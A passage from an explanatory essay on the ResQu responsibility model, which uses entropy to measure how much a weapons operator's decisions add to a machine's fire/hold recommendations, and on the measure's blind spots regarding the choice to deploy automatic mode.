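Official assurances that a human is "in the loop" reveal little about how much that person affects the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020). They measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains after accounting for what the machine did. If the machine's output fully determines the outcome, the person contributed nothing of their own.

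The measure is

human share = H(outcome | machine's part) / H(outcome)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is highest, at 1 bit, when the event is as likely as not, and zero when the event is certain.

Suppose a machine outputs "fire" for half of all tracks and "hold" for the rest, and an operator follows it 99 percent of the time in either case. Before the output is known, the operator is equally likely to fire or hold, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once it is known, there is only a 1 percent chance that the operator will disagree, which leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore about 8 percent.

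| How often the operator follows the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50%, as if by tossing a coin | 100% |

An operator who presses a button before every launch but never disagrees with the machine has a share of zero, the same as no operator. A person's control over shots can therefore be called nominal if the machine's output alone predicts the outcomes almost as well as the machine's output and the person's decisions together. Armed forces could estimate the share by logging what the software recommended and what the operator did during exercises.

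A high share is not necessarily a good one. In the last row of the table, an operator who ignores the machine and fires at random gets the maximum score. The problem is clearer in the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, where half of the 20 hostile labels were wrong. The operator who caught most of the wrong labels has a share of 16.8 percent, assuming no shots at unflagged aircraft. An operator who tossed a coin for each flagged aircraft would score 17.5 percent, while leaving five friendly aircraft in danger instead of one and letting half the attackers through.

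The share will also be low if the machine is nearly always right and the operator, after checking each label against separate evidence, nearly always agrees with it. The figure therefore cannot show whether anyone thought about a particular crew, as Christof Heyns wanted. It measures what people changed and doesn't establish blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done.

The measure as applied here also leaves out the choice to deploy. In automatic mode with a passive supervisor, the human share of each shot is zero, even though an officer chose that mode. Suppose the officer switches the battery to automatic on half of all occasions and otherwise keeps it from firing, and the machine again labels half of all tracks "fire". The battery then fires at a quarter of the tracks, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 0.81 bits. Knowing the machine's label reduces that to an average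 of 0.5 bits, because a "fire" label may or may not lead to a shot. The human share rises from zero to 62 percent, although the officer has not looked at any of the aircraft.

The exact figure depends on how often the officer uses automatic mode, and it would return to zero if the officer always left that mode on. A minister who insists that humans remain responsible for an automatic battery therefore needs to show that someone decides when to switch it on, and sometimes decides against it. The Senate committee wants the weapon to record how it chose each target. It would be easier to have officers write a short reason each time they selected or refused automatic mode, and after a mistaken shoot-down investigators might learn more from those notes about who should answer for it.
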